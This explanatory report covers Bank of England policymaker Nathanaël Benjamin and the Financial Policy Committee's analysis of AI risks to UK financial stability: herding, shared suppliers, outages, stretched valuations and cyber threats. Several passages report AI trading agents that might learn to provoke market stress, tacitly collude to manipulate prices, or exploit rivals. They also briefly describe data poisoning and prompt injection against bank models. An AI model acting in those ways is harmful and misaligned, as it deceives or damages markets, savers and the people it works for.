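# Nathanaël Benjamin on AI and Financial Stability at the Bank of England

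## Who is Nathanaël Benjamin, and what has he said about AI himself?

Nathanaël (Nat) Benjamin is the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk. He also sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies, monitors and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Financial stability means the system's ability to keep providing payments, credit and insurance when shocks hit. As banks, insurers and funds adopt artificial intelligence (AI), the committee has to judge whether it makes such shocks more likely or harder to absorb. Benjamin has written little on that question in his own name. The two paragraphs on it in his December 2023 questionnaire for Parliament are longer than everything on AI in four speeches he gave between June 2025 and July 2026 combined.

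Benjamin's background is in risk. His official Bank of England biography, *Nathanaël Benjamin*, lists a degree from the École Centrale de Paris and an Oxford doctorate in applied probability. In 2004 he joined the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, where he supervised how firms measured their risks. During the 2008 crisis he worked on failing banks, including Iceland's Kaupthing, and then spent 2008 to 2010 on secondment at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*, he says he took part in the first public stress test of American banks, in 2009. A stress test estimates whether a bank's capital would survive a severe downturn. Back in London, he headed the division that enabled the Bank of England to test the major UK banks side by side.

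In 2015 he took charge of a new unit overseeing the financial risks on the Bank's own balance sheet, and in 2020 he was interim chief financial officer. From October 2021 he ran authorisations, regulatory technology and international supervision, which made him responsible for supervising foreign banks in the UK. The Bank of England (2023) announced his present post in November 2023, and he reports to Sarah Breeden, the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability. His first term on the FPC began on 4 December 2023. Governor Andrew Bailey has reappointed him for a second term, to 3 December 2029, after consulting the Chancellor, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026).

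### The committee and its task

The FPC has 13 members: six Bank staff, five external members, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (the separate regulator of conduct and markets) and a non-voting Treasury representative. The Governor chairs it. Benjamin is a member, and his post also makes him responsible for keeping the committee running well and preparing the analysis behind its policy judgments, according to EconoTimes.

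The FPC's conclusions are not necessarily his personal opinions. In 2023, when he had only just joined the FPC, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked him for a case where he had disagreed with the FPC's consensus. He replied that he supported the direction of its work, and that his time as a bank supervisor had left him with "greater concerns" about private equity and private credit. He did not mention AI in that answer.

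Parliament set up the FPC after the 2008 crisis because checking each bank separately had not kept the system safe. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), another part of the Bank, supervises individual banks and insurers. The FPC's work is macroprudential, meaning it concerns the safety of the whole system. In *Picking what matters*, Benjamin (2025) explains the difference using the economic idea of an externality. When a firm in trouble sells assets to protect its balance sheet, the sale is prudent for that firm, but it pushes down the price of those assets and makes everyone else who holds them poorer. The seller does not take that loss into account, and a supervisor responsible only for the seller has no particular reason to do so either.

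He defended the distinction before a House of Lords committee on 5 November 2025. Baroness Noakes asked what worry could remain once every bank had added up its exposures to private markets and satisfied its supervisor. In the transcript, the Financial Services Regulation Committee's *Growth of private markets in the UK following reforms introduced after 2008* (2025), Benjamin accepts that such banks would be resilient, but says nobody would yet know how the banks, funds and insurers would all react to the same shock, whether those reactions were compatible, and what would be left for the companies that depend on their money.

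He uses "systemic risk" to mean trouble that spreads through the financial system and harms the wider economy. To address it, the committee can make recommendations to virtually any UK authority, or warn markets publicly and leave them to act. It also sets a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and can run down in bad ones, and it kept that buffer at 2% in November 2026.

### What he has said about AI and technology

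Before he joined the FPC, Benjamin spoke about technology as a supervisor of individual banks. The Stack's *Investment Bank boards urged to get a grip on technology risk* reports a speech from his time in international supervision in which he told boards to understand the risks of new technology. He also wanted them to build into their decisions operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important services running or restore them after a disruption. He said a "mere sliver" of the earnings from a very profitable decade would help them prepare.

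The questionnaire followed in December 2023. The Treasury Committee asked about inflation, non-banks, climate change, digital currencies and mortgages, but not AI. It ended by asking whether he wished to highlight any other risk. The first he named was AI and machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data), and how the financial system adopts them.

Benjamin began with the benefits of AI, which he said included efficiency, better risk management and new products. He said firms and their supervisors had a part to play in controlling the risks, but the situation was changing fast and "it is not clear that sectoral regulation is keeping pace". Sectoral regulation means rules written for one industry, such as banking. He also doubted whether such rules were calibrated to the complexity of the problem.

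He also wrote that wider adoption "could conceivably" threaten financial stability by amplifying herding (many market participants making the same trades at once) or other procyclical behaviour, which makes booms and slumps more extreme. It might also increase cyber risk and make firms more interconnected. He called further study essential and expected the FPC to take up the subject in 2024. The committee published a report on AI in April 2025.

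This is valuable evidence of his views mainly because nobody had prompted it, but the analysis is thin. He names channels through which harm might spread without tracing any of them step by step or saying how likely they are, and "conceivably" is a weak word. His doubt about regulation is more striking because he had just spent two years running a large supervisory directorate. That doubt was about the rules of 2023, though, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his verdict on the rules of 2026.

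Other answers in the questionnaire cover topics that now often come up in discussions of AI in finance, though he did not mention AI in any of them. He wrote that outsourcing to critical third parties, the suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, matters as much for the system as for single firms. He made better macroprudential oversight of operational resilience one of his priorities, and he wanted more international work on cyber risk.

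At his appointment hearing on 9 January 2024, Benjamin told MPs that private equity and private credit deserved "particular focus" now that cheap money had ended, and that banks' exposure to them was hard to quantify, according to Reuters' *Risks from private equity and credit need attention, BoE regulator says* (2024). The Treasury Committee then found that he had the professional competence and personal independence for the post.

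His speeches that year covered similar topics. In *Not-so-private questions*, Benjamin (2024) examined private equity funds, which buy companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, and warned that banks could suffer "significant and correlated losses" on lending connected to these funds. In *Late call*, given in July, Benjamin (2024) discussed the collateral that trading partners demand from one another. He argued that if lenders collect too little of it in good times, borrowing builds up and can unravel in bad times.

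AI returns in *Picking what matters*, which he gave to an investment management summit on 11 June 2025. He mentions it four times, each time in a list or a passing example:

- The adoption of AI is one of several changes under way in finance, along with digitalisation and the response to climate change. He calls them potentially transformative and expects both new opportunities and new operational risks.
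- The FPC's recent work on identifying risks has included AI, next to climate change and the growing concentration of critical suppliers.
- Good regulation can create the conditions for the safe adoption of AI, cloud computing and distributed ledgers (shared databases that several parties keep in step).
- Small companies might use new equity finance to invest in AI and so raise their productivity.

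The second of these is the most informative because of where it comes in the speech. Benjamin describes three ways the committee works. It identifies risks by asking whether a change materially threatens the services households and businesses rely on. If a risk proves systemic, the committee acts or supports another authority that is acting. If the risk is not systemic at present, or somebody is already dealing with it, the committee monitors it. Benjamin puts AI under identification. So in June 2025 he was describing AI as something the committee had been assessing, and he did not say that it had found a systemic threat. Because he was reporting the committee's work, we learn less about his own opinion even from this than from the questionnaire.

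On 16 July 2025, Benjamin gave a speech, *Getting liquidity where it is needed*, about how cash and easily sold assets move between banks and other institutions (Benjamin, 2025). He does not mention AI. The closest he comes is saying that money can leave a bank faster in a digital world, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

One exchange in the Lords that November has some bearing on automated models, although it was about a type of contract through which banks pass loan risk to investors. Lord Eatwell objected that banks estimate the risk in these contracts from historical correlations, which all change in a real shock, and asked how anyone could model the shock in advance. Benjamin agreed with the objection. He said that because nobody knows beforehand which correlations will hold, the answer is to run a range of stresses and test under many scenarios whether the risk has really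 left the bank. Any model that learns from past data faces the same difficulty, but he was not asked about that and did not say it.

In early December 2025, the day after the FPC published its Financial Stability Report, Benjamin spoke to businesses in Newcastle. This appears to be the speech he later cites as *Removing Frictions*. A year earlier the Chancellor had asked the committee where finance could do more for economic growth, and Benjamin presented its answer. One of its three priorities was the responsible adoption of innovative technology by financial firms. He mentioned AI once, alongside distributed ledgers, as a technology with the potential to "reshape productivity growth".

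He then describes two obstacles, an ageing payments infrastructure and the cost of defending against cyber attack. He says attackers often reach a large company through its suppliers, many of which are small financial technology firms for which strong defences are a financial burden. His remedies are clearer guidance for such firms, more published information about threats, and "sandboxes" in which they can test new business models. He also says that rapid technological advances raise the risk of disruption, but he does not say that attackers are using AI.

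The Newcastle speech sounds more welcoming of AI than the questionnaire, but this is not enough to show that his view changed. Parliament had asked him about risks, while the Chancellor had asked the committee about growth, and he mentioned benefits as well as risks in 2023.

In *It's all about the role of money*, a speech of 21 July 2026, Benjamin (2026) again does not mention AI. The phrase "technological advances" appears near the end, in a list of developments that will raise new policy questions. Bailey, by contrast, had given a speech in Sheffield two months earlier titled *Can AI make cutlery?* The Bank of England's running list, *Speeches*, has one later entry for Benjamin, *A unique vantage point*, given to a derivatives forum on 1 October 2026.

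### The approach behind the speeches

Most of what Benjamin says in public is about how to decide which risks deserve attention. He calls his method a "pivot to the macro", which means relating any question about financial stability to the reason stability matters. For him, that reason is economic welfare, including long-term growth. In April 2024 he called stability a means to the welfare of the British people, and he has repeated the idea in most of his major speeches since.

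The idea matters because financial instability is so costly. In *Picking what matters*, Benjamin says that UK growth averaged just under 3% a year in the 15 years before 2008 and has barely exceeded 1% in the 15 years since, and he attributes a large part of the weakness to scarring from the crisis. He cites Basel Committee analysis that puts the average cost of a past banking crisis at around 60% of GDP, while in July 2026 he uses a Bank of England figure of around 43%.

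Because Benjamin treats stability as a means, he also sees a limit to how much of it is desirable. Rules designed to protect against every conceivable shock would choke growth and produce what he calls, borrowing the phrase, the "stability of the graveyard". In Newcastle he told his audience that the FPC worries about too little risk-taking in good times as well as about shocks in bad ones. He could cite two decisions consistent with this. The committee had made its main bank stress test less frequent, and it had just lowered its benchmark for banks' highest-quality capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. He wants the financial system to absorb shocks rather than amplify them, but he does not want it to be free of risk.

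In his July 2026 speech, Benjamin grounds this approach more firmly in the functions of money. Money stores value, provides a unit for stating prices and debts, and serves as a means of payment. He proposes that financial stability policy should focus most directly on whatever impairs those functions or the financial services that deliver them. He uses this principle to work out how strictly to regulate different kinds of institution.

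Banks come first because they create money. When a bank makes a loan, it creates a deposit that the depositor expects to be able to withdraw in full on demand. This is why banks are subject to capital rules, deposit insurance and supervision, and why they can routinely borrow from the central bank. Private credit funds and hedge funds cannot create money. Their investors hold products whose value rises and falls, and they bear any losses, while money in current accounts keeps its face value. Benjamin argues that the case for regulating these funds like banks is therefore weaker, even though a sudden withdrawal of their lending could still hurt the companies that rely on it.

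Hedge funds are the hard case because they borrow heavily to trade in markets that everyone else depends on. They do much of this borrowing in the repo market for gilts (UK government bonds). In a repo, a fund sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back later, so the bonds serve as security for a loan. If many funds have to unwind these positions abruptly, the gilt market can seize up. Should the authorities cap how much a hedge fund may borrow?

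Benjamin says no, for two reasons. First, the financial system depends on the market working, not on any particular fund surviving. Second, a large fund moves borrowing and cash around a global portfolio, so a limit on the fund as a whole might not restrain what it does in the gilt market. He would look first at the activity. The options under discussion include a minimum "haircut", which would require the borrower to put up bonds worth more than the cash it receives, and more central clearing, where a clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. Such measures would apply to a given trade whatever type of institution was borrowing.

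One objection is that a failing hedge fund can take its lenders down with it. Benjamin answers in a footnote that bank capital and stress tests are there to cover such losses, as they are for any other exposure. His own answers from 2023 make this less reassuring. He wrote then that in his experience as a supervisor firms had "often struggled to avoid large counterparty concentrations". He would presumably reply that this is a reason to supervise the banks better. He also makes an exception to his preference for activities. He supports rules requiring money market funds, as a class, to hold enough liquid assets to pay investors who want to leave, because the weakness of those funds is tied directly to the working of core funding markets.

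Benjamin does not apply any of this to AI, so what follows is an inference from his argument. If many funds traded gilts with AI models that tended to make the same mistake, then on his reasoning the authorities would look first at the terms on which anyone can borrow in that market, and only later, if at all, at special rules for funds that use AI. His argument is harder to apply to a technology company whose AI model many banks share. Such a company creates no money and may not trade in any market, so his case for regulating banks and his preference for regulating activities offer little guidance on how to oversee it. But if its failure stopped people from making payments, it would impair one of the functions of money, which by his test would make it a matter for financial stability policy.

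## How could AI lead banks and markets to make the same mistakes?

In 2023, Benjamin named herding as a danger of AI but did not explain how it would happen. The FPC explained it in April 2025 in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, an edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. The document lists Benjamin as a committee member but attributes no argument to him. The committee has four concerns: AI in the core financial decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, reliance on a small number of AI suppliers, and cyber attack.

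In both lending and trading, a supervisor may be satisfied that one firm has tested its model properly and still not notice that many other firms' models have the same flaw.

### Lending and insurance

A bank that lends to households or companies screens applicants, scores the ones that remain, sets an interest rate and puts money aside for expected losses. According to the committee, some UK firms were using AI at various points in this process by April 2025, although its use in managing credit risk was still at an early stage overall. The committee gives the example of gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Insurers had gone further and were widely using AI models to set prices and decide which risks to accept.

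A lender that uses AI to draw on more kinds of data may find creditworthy small companies that it would have rejected using older methods. Better estimates of risk also make the lender itself safer.

Lenders can make the same mistakes when their AI models have much in common. Suppose many lenders train their models on the same data library, and the data come mostly from years of low unemployment. Each model underestimates the risk of lending to the same kind of borrower. The lenders all offer these borrowers cheap loans, and competition does not correct the price, because each lender sees its rivals quoting similar rates. When unemployment rises, all the lenders take losses at once. They cut back on new lending together, and even borrowers whose risk the models estimated correctly struggle to get credit.

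In the committee's more general version of this sequence, a shared error leads firms to misprice credit, several important firms eventually take losses, and a loss of confidence may spread the trouble further. A shared error can also cause models to overstate the risk posed by some group. Its members may then be unable to get a loan or insurance anywhere, and firms may later face legal claims.

Lenders may not catch the error early, because loans often take years to go bad and the results look fine until then. With a simple scorecard, an analyst can see how many points the model gives for income and ask whether that makes sense in a recession, but a complex model has no such list of points. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of firms using AI said they had some method of explaining their models. The most popular methods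 estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. From this, a risk manager might learn that a borrower's postcode matters a lot, but not whether the link between postcode and default will hold in a downturn.

Some models also keep changing as new data arrive, so the version in use may not be the one the bank's validators approved. A bank that checks its results against its competitors' will be falsely reassured if their models have the same flaw.

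The committee compares this scenario with the 2008 crisis, which grew partly out of a collective mispricing of risk. The comparison shows that the mechanism is real, but also that people can make the same mistake together without AI. Lenders already share credit data, rating agencies and statistical methods. The added risk from AI depends on how much more alike it would make them, which the committee does not measure.

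### How much firms use AI, and how much they let it decide

The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks. The Bank of England reported in November 2024 that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that another 10% planned to start within three years. Adoption was highest among insurers, at 95%, and international banks, at 94%.

Firms rated 62% of their AI applications as low and 16% as high in "materiality", which is roughly an application's importance to the business and its finances. The high-rated ones were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, which include the areas where a shared pricing error would do the most damage.

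Respondents said that 55% of applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. Almost half the firms (46%) said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought models from outside.

The Bank and the FCA published a newer survey in October 2026. It was voluntary, stayed open until 31 July and asked about AI agents as well as older techniques, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Adoption had reached 86%, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the survey's figures for these:

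| What the agents may do | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some firms evidently reported more than one kind of agent.

Firms remain even more cautious about using AI in trading. Fewer than one in ten expected to have agents executing trades within a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* report. The article adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

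These numbers are self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the full 2026 survey. The 2% figure from 2024 is a share of applications and the newer 2% is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether autonomy has changed. Neither figure measures how much money the autonomous systems control, which matters most for financial stability.

### From similar models to a fire sale

A loan can take years to go bad, but a trading model can lose money in seconds. The committee's concern about markets is that AI could lead many participants to hold similar positions and then to act alike under stress. Step by step, it would work like this:

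1. Funds use the same model, train on the same data or settle on very similar designs. Dependence on a few suppliers would make this more likely.
2. Their models read the same information in the same way, so the funds buy the same assets, often with borrowed money.
3. Some outside shock lowers the price of those assets.
4. The models react alike and lenders demand more collateral, so the funds all try to sell at once and find few buyers.
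5. The price falls further. This causes losses at firms that had not planned to sell, including firms that use no AI, and some of them now have to sell too.

Much of the effect of the last two steps comes from borrowing. A fund might hold £100 million of bonds, bought with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money, so its holdings are ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2%, the bonds are worth £98 million and only £8 million of the fund's own money is left. To get back to ten times, it can hold only £80 million of bonds, so it must sell £18 million worth, almost a fifth of what it has. One fund can do this without much trouble, but if fifty funds do it on the same afternoon, their sales may push prices down another 2%.

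This is the externality Benjamin describes in his speeches. The committee had already examined this kind of selling in its system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise that asks many kinds of firm how they would act under the same stress. The committee cares about the result because companies and governments raise money in these markets.

In 2025, the committee's contacts at high-frequency trading firms and computer-driven hedge funds gave it some reassurance about how similar their models were. These firms tended to build their models in-house, and no single technique outperformed the others in all cases. Where they used neural networks, a person usually remained involved. Networks that trade entirely on their own need far more good data than many markets can supply, and they can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training.

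That scarcity of data slows adoption, but it may also make models more alike. Severe market crises are rare, so firms training models for the next one will probably use the same few episodes.

### Hall's warnings about trading agents

In May 2024, a year before the committee's report, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, raised these questions in *Monsters in the deep*, a speech at the University of Exeter. He described two ways firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. One was that trading algorithms might make markets more correlated and brittle. According to the Bank of England's summary, a market full of autonomous AI traders might get information into prices better than human traders do, but be less resilient to shocks.

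The other concern was that an algorithm's incentives might diverge from the public good. An algorithm with the goal of making money might learn to make periods of stress more likely because it earns most during them. The committee repeated this concern in 2025, adding that such a model might also exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies. Making models more diverse would not solve this, since one sufficiently capable model could cause the damage alone.

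Hall returned to the subject in a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on firms continuing to quote prices to buyers and sellers. If agents did this job and all withdrew at once, even modest sales could push prices down sharply.

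AI trading programs may be able to collude without a secret agreement. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation of AI programs trading with one another. The programs did not communicate, but by repeatedly responding to each other's moves, they could gradually come to manipulate prices. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen in a real market. The harm would also differ from that of a crash, because collusion could distort prices even when markets are calm.

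Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden, like Hall, raised this concern when she spoke about AI at a central banking conference in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports that she thinks trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation.

By November the whole committee was discussing agents, and it extended the argument from traders to savers. According to Business Quarter, the FPC believes that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, even if every agent works as its owner intended. An agent that moves a household's savings whenever bad news about a bank appears may serve that household well. But if a million households had one, the bank could lose its deposits before anyone had checked whether the news was true. The committee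 still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

### When AI would steady markets instead

The committee also thinks AI could make markets safer. A fund that uses its data better may notice that it is overexposed and cut its borrowing before a shock, so that it isn't forced to sell. AI could also help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has noted that this might make investors' holdings less alike.

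I would not rely too heavily on the first of these, because a fund that measures its risks better may feel able to borrow more, which would leave it no safer than before.

In a 2024 column, *AI financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann, two economists who study systemic risk, discuss what determines whether the outcome is good or bad. When a shock hits, a firm can stay in the market or run. If its AI rates the shock as minor, the best course is to hold on or even buy, which steadies prices. If it predicts a crisis, the best course is to get out before everyone else. The choice depends on the severity of the shock, the objective the firm has given its AI, and what the AI predicts other firms will do.

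Suppose a bond is worth £100 if most funds hold it through the shock, and a fund that sells immediately gets £95. Holding is then better. But if most funds sell, a fund that holds ends up with £80 and one that sells promptly gets £88, so selling is better. Either outcome can sustain itself, so the same bond can end up at £100 or £80 depending on what the funds expect one another to do.

On this account, similar models can steady the market if they all lead firms to hold their positions. Similarity makes firms more likely to choose the same course, and the models' speed leaves less time to change it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make crises more intense, with events that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours.

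### An example with ten lenders

A simple calculation shows how much shared models can matter. It compares ten lenders that use independent models with ten that all use the same model. In both cases, each lender has a 10% chance of making a serious pricing error.

| Outcome | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No lender errs | 34.9% | 90% |
| At least one lender errs | 65.1% | 10% |
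| Five or more err together | 0.16% | 10% |
| All ten err together | 0.00000001% | 10% |
| Expected number of lenders in error | 1 | 1 |

A supervisor looking at any one lender would see the same 10% risk in both cases, and the expected number of errors is also the same. But errors at half or more of the lenders are about 60 times as likely with the shared model. Nine times out of ten, the shared model causes no errors at any lender, and the resulting long quiet periods could easily be mistaken for safety.

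Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten err, and each lender's separate mistakes bring its total chance of error to 10%. Five or more lenders then err together about 5% of the time. So even when lenders share only part of their risk, the shared part causes nearly all joint failures.

The example gives the shared model the same chance of error as each of the ten it replaces, but it might be better, because its makers can spend more on testing it. If its chance of error were 1%, a joint failure would be a tenth as likely as in the table, though still about six times as likely as with independent models. The example also assumes that all lenders are the same size and all errors equally costly. It leaves out whether lenders have enough capital to absorb their losses, how soon somebody would find the flaw, and whether staff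 would overrule the model. The independent case understates the risk of joint failure today, because human lenders have never made their mistakes independently.

### The price of AI-related shares

Investors can also make a shared mistake about AI itself by paying too much for the companies that build it. This could hurt the financial system even if no bank or fund used AI in its own decisions.

In December 2025 the FPC warned that valuations were "particularly stretched" for companies focused on AI, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. In July 2026 it was concerned that they had become "more stretched", AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reports. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also noted a substantial increase in borrowing to invest in shares. Such borrowing makes high prices more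 dangerous, because investors who have borrowed may have to sell when prices fall.

Prices then fell. Companies in the Nasdaq composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026 before partly recovering, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. The committee found that some hedge funds had amplified the price moves by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient.

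This is only mildly reassuring. Valuations still looked high after the falls and depended heavily on future profits, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026). The committee warns that in a more severe shock, investors who lose money on shares could sell other assets, including government bonds, to reduce their borrowing.

If AI companies earn much less than investors expect, bondholders and private credit funds could lose money as well as shareholders. The Bank estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The committee calls the financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", so it may be hard to tell in advance who will bear the largest losses.

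## What if a shared AI provider fails or attackers use AI?

Banks that rent the same AI model can make the same mistakes and can all lose access to it at the same time. The committee's two remaining concerns in April 2025 were reliance on a few suppliers and cyber attacks. Benjamin had mentioned both briefly in 2023, but the detailed analysis comes from the committee and from colleagues such as Liz Oakes, one of its external members.

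### Cloud, models and data

A bank that uses AI usually depends on outside providers for computing power, models or data, and often for all three. The Bank of England pointed out in April 2025 that even a bank that builds its own model may run it on a cloud provider's computers and train it on another company's data.

Each of these markets tends towards few suppliers, but for different reasons. Cloud providers rent out computing power from data centres that cost billions to build, and a bank that has written its software around one provider's tools finds it slow and expensive to leave. The most powerful models cost so much to develop that only a company with a great many customers can recover the money. Some model makers also own the cloud their models run on, which makes it harder for others to compete. Data suppliers benefit from wide coverage, because a lender would rather buy credit records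 on nearly every borrower than on half of them.

In the 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, a third of firms' AI applications came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These percentages don't show how much of a bank's business would stop if one of those suppliers failed, and firms' use of AI has grown a good deal since 2024.

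Open-source models reduce dependence on the companies that make them, because a bank can run one itself. But the bank may still rent cloud computing to do so.

A bank can also be less well protected than it thinks. It might buy from two model companies so that one can replace the other if it fails, without realising that both run on the same cloud. Even if it checks, it can't see whether many other banks have chosen the same backup. The authorities should get a better view from 18 March 2027, when new rules will require firms to report their important suppliers in a common format, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) of its November meeting.

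### How one outage reaches many banks' customers

Suppose thirty banks use one company's AI model to check payments for fraud, and on a Friday morning a faulty update stops the model from responding. The payment system still works, but each bank must hold its payments, send them unchecked or ask staff to check them, and staff can get through perhaps one in a hundred. Most of the banks hold them. By the afternoon, house purchases are falling through, and companies are waiting for money they had planned to use for wages.

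The trouble can then spread from payments to the banks' own finances. In a speech on 14 May 2026, Oakes said an outage might leave a bank unable to hand over collateral or meet a margin call, a demand for more collateral after prices have moved. Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a bank from one that has run out of money. If depositors start to withdraw their savings, even a bank with good loans could run short of cash.

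How long customers would need to replace a supplier matters more than the supplier's size. A large supplier's failure would cause little disruption if its hundred banks could all switch to a rival within an hour, while ten banks that need six months to replace a much smaller one may have to stop providing a service. Replacing an AI model can be slow because the new model may classify the same payment differently, so the bank has to test it again. The rival may also lack the capacity to take on every customer at once.

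The best-known real case is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which was not an AI failure. The cyber security company sent a flawed update to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The Bank of England notes that the outage took down some important banking and payment services, among others. The case shows how quickly one supplier's mistake can reach many banks. Because the services recovered, it does not show that such a mistake would cause a financial crisis. In November 2026 the committee drew the same lesson from recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft.

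### The regime for critical third parties

UK regulators could always tell a bank to manage its suppliers, but they had little power over the suppliers themselves. The FPC had watched the risk from growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers since 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament responded in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

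According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, a regulator will usually recommend a company to the Treasury, which writes to the company if it sees merit in the case. The company then has three months to argue its side, and the Treasury has up to three more to decide. The Treasury also tells the company which of its services count as "material".

Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, including acting prudently and dealing openly with the regulators, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. More detailed rules apply to their material services. The companies must map what each service depends on, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and tell regulators and customers about serious incidents.

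The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound nobody until the Treasury designated the first companies eighteen months later. There were nine by December 2026, as Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports:

- In July 2026 the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that serve the UK.
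- In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

None of the nine is a specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designation does not automatically cover those models. A company does not have to be large to be designated. Form3 is tiny next to Microsoft, but banks use its technology to make payments.

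Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Designation does not mean that regulators endorse a supplier, because their oversight covers only the resilience of the services that UK financial firms receive, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The regime should therefore make a shared model less likely to stop working, but it does little about one that misprices loans.

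The European Union moved sooner, designating 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). The UK regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate with their European counterparts on overseeing such companies. They are still working out who should pay for the UK regime, and a consultation on recovering its cost runs until 19 January 2027.

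In April 2025 the FPC thought some suppliers of data and AI models might eventually become critical third parties. By November 2026 it had concluded that the regime for critical third parties "would only partially address some risks" from the most advanced AI, and said the regulators would keep assessing AI providers.

### How AI helps attackers and defenders

Many cyber attacks exploit a flaw in software before anyone has fixed it. AI can search code for such flaws much faster than people, which gives defenders less time to fix them. It can also help attackers impersonate people. An employee who would ignore a clumsy email might authorise a transfer after a video call with what looks and sounds like the finance director.

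Defenders can use the same abilities. A software company can search its own code and fix the flaws before attackers find them, and a bank can use AI to spot malicious programs or suspicious transactions. In 2025 the committee described a possible "technological arms race" and said the overall effect on financial stability was uncertain.

A bank's own AI systems also give attackers new targets. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data, which may cause a fraud detector to treat certain fraudulent payments as normal. In prompt injection, the attacker feeds a chatbot text that manipulates it into revealing confidential information. If many banks use the same model, an attack that works at one may work at all of them.

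### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the committee said that rapid progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber attack and operational failure. New models prompted this concern, in particular Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* relies heavily on tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. In one test, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to work out how a piece of software functioned, which takes a human expert about 12 hours. The newest models were also the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks.

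Those networks had nobody defending them, so the tests do not show that AI can reliably break into a well-defended bank. Governor Bailey (2026) made this point in a 9 July letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee. He added that the models seemed so far to have been used mainly to find and repair flaws, and that developers were restricting access to the most powerful ones. He did not expect these limits to last. According to evidence the committee cites, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and their safeguards are often easy to remove.

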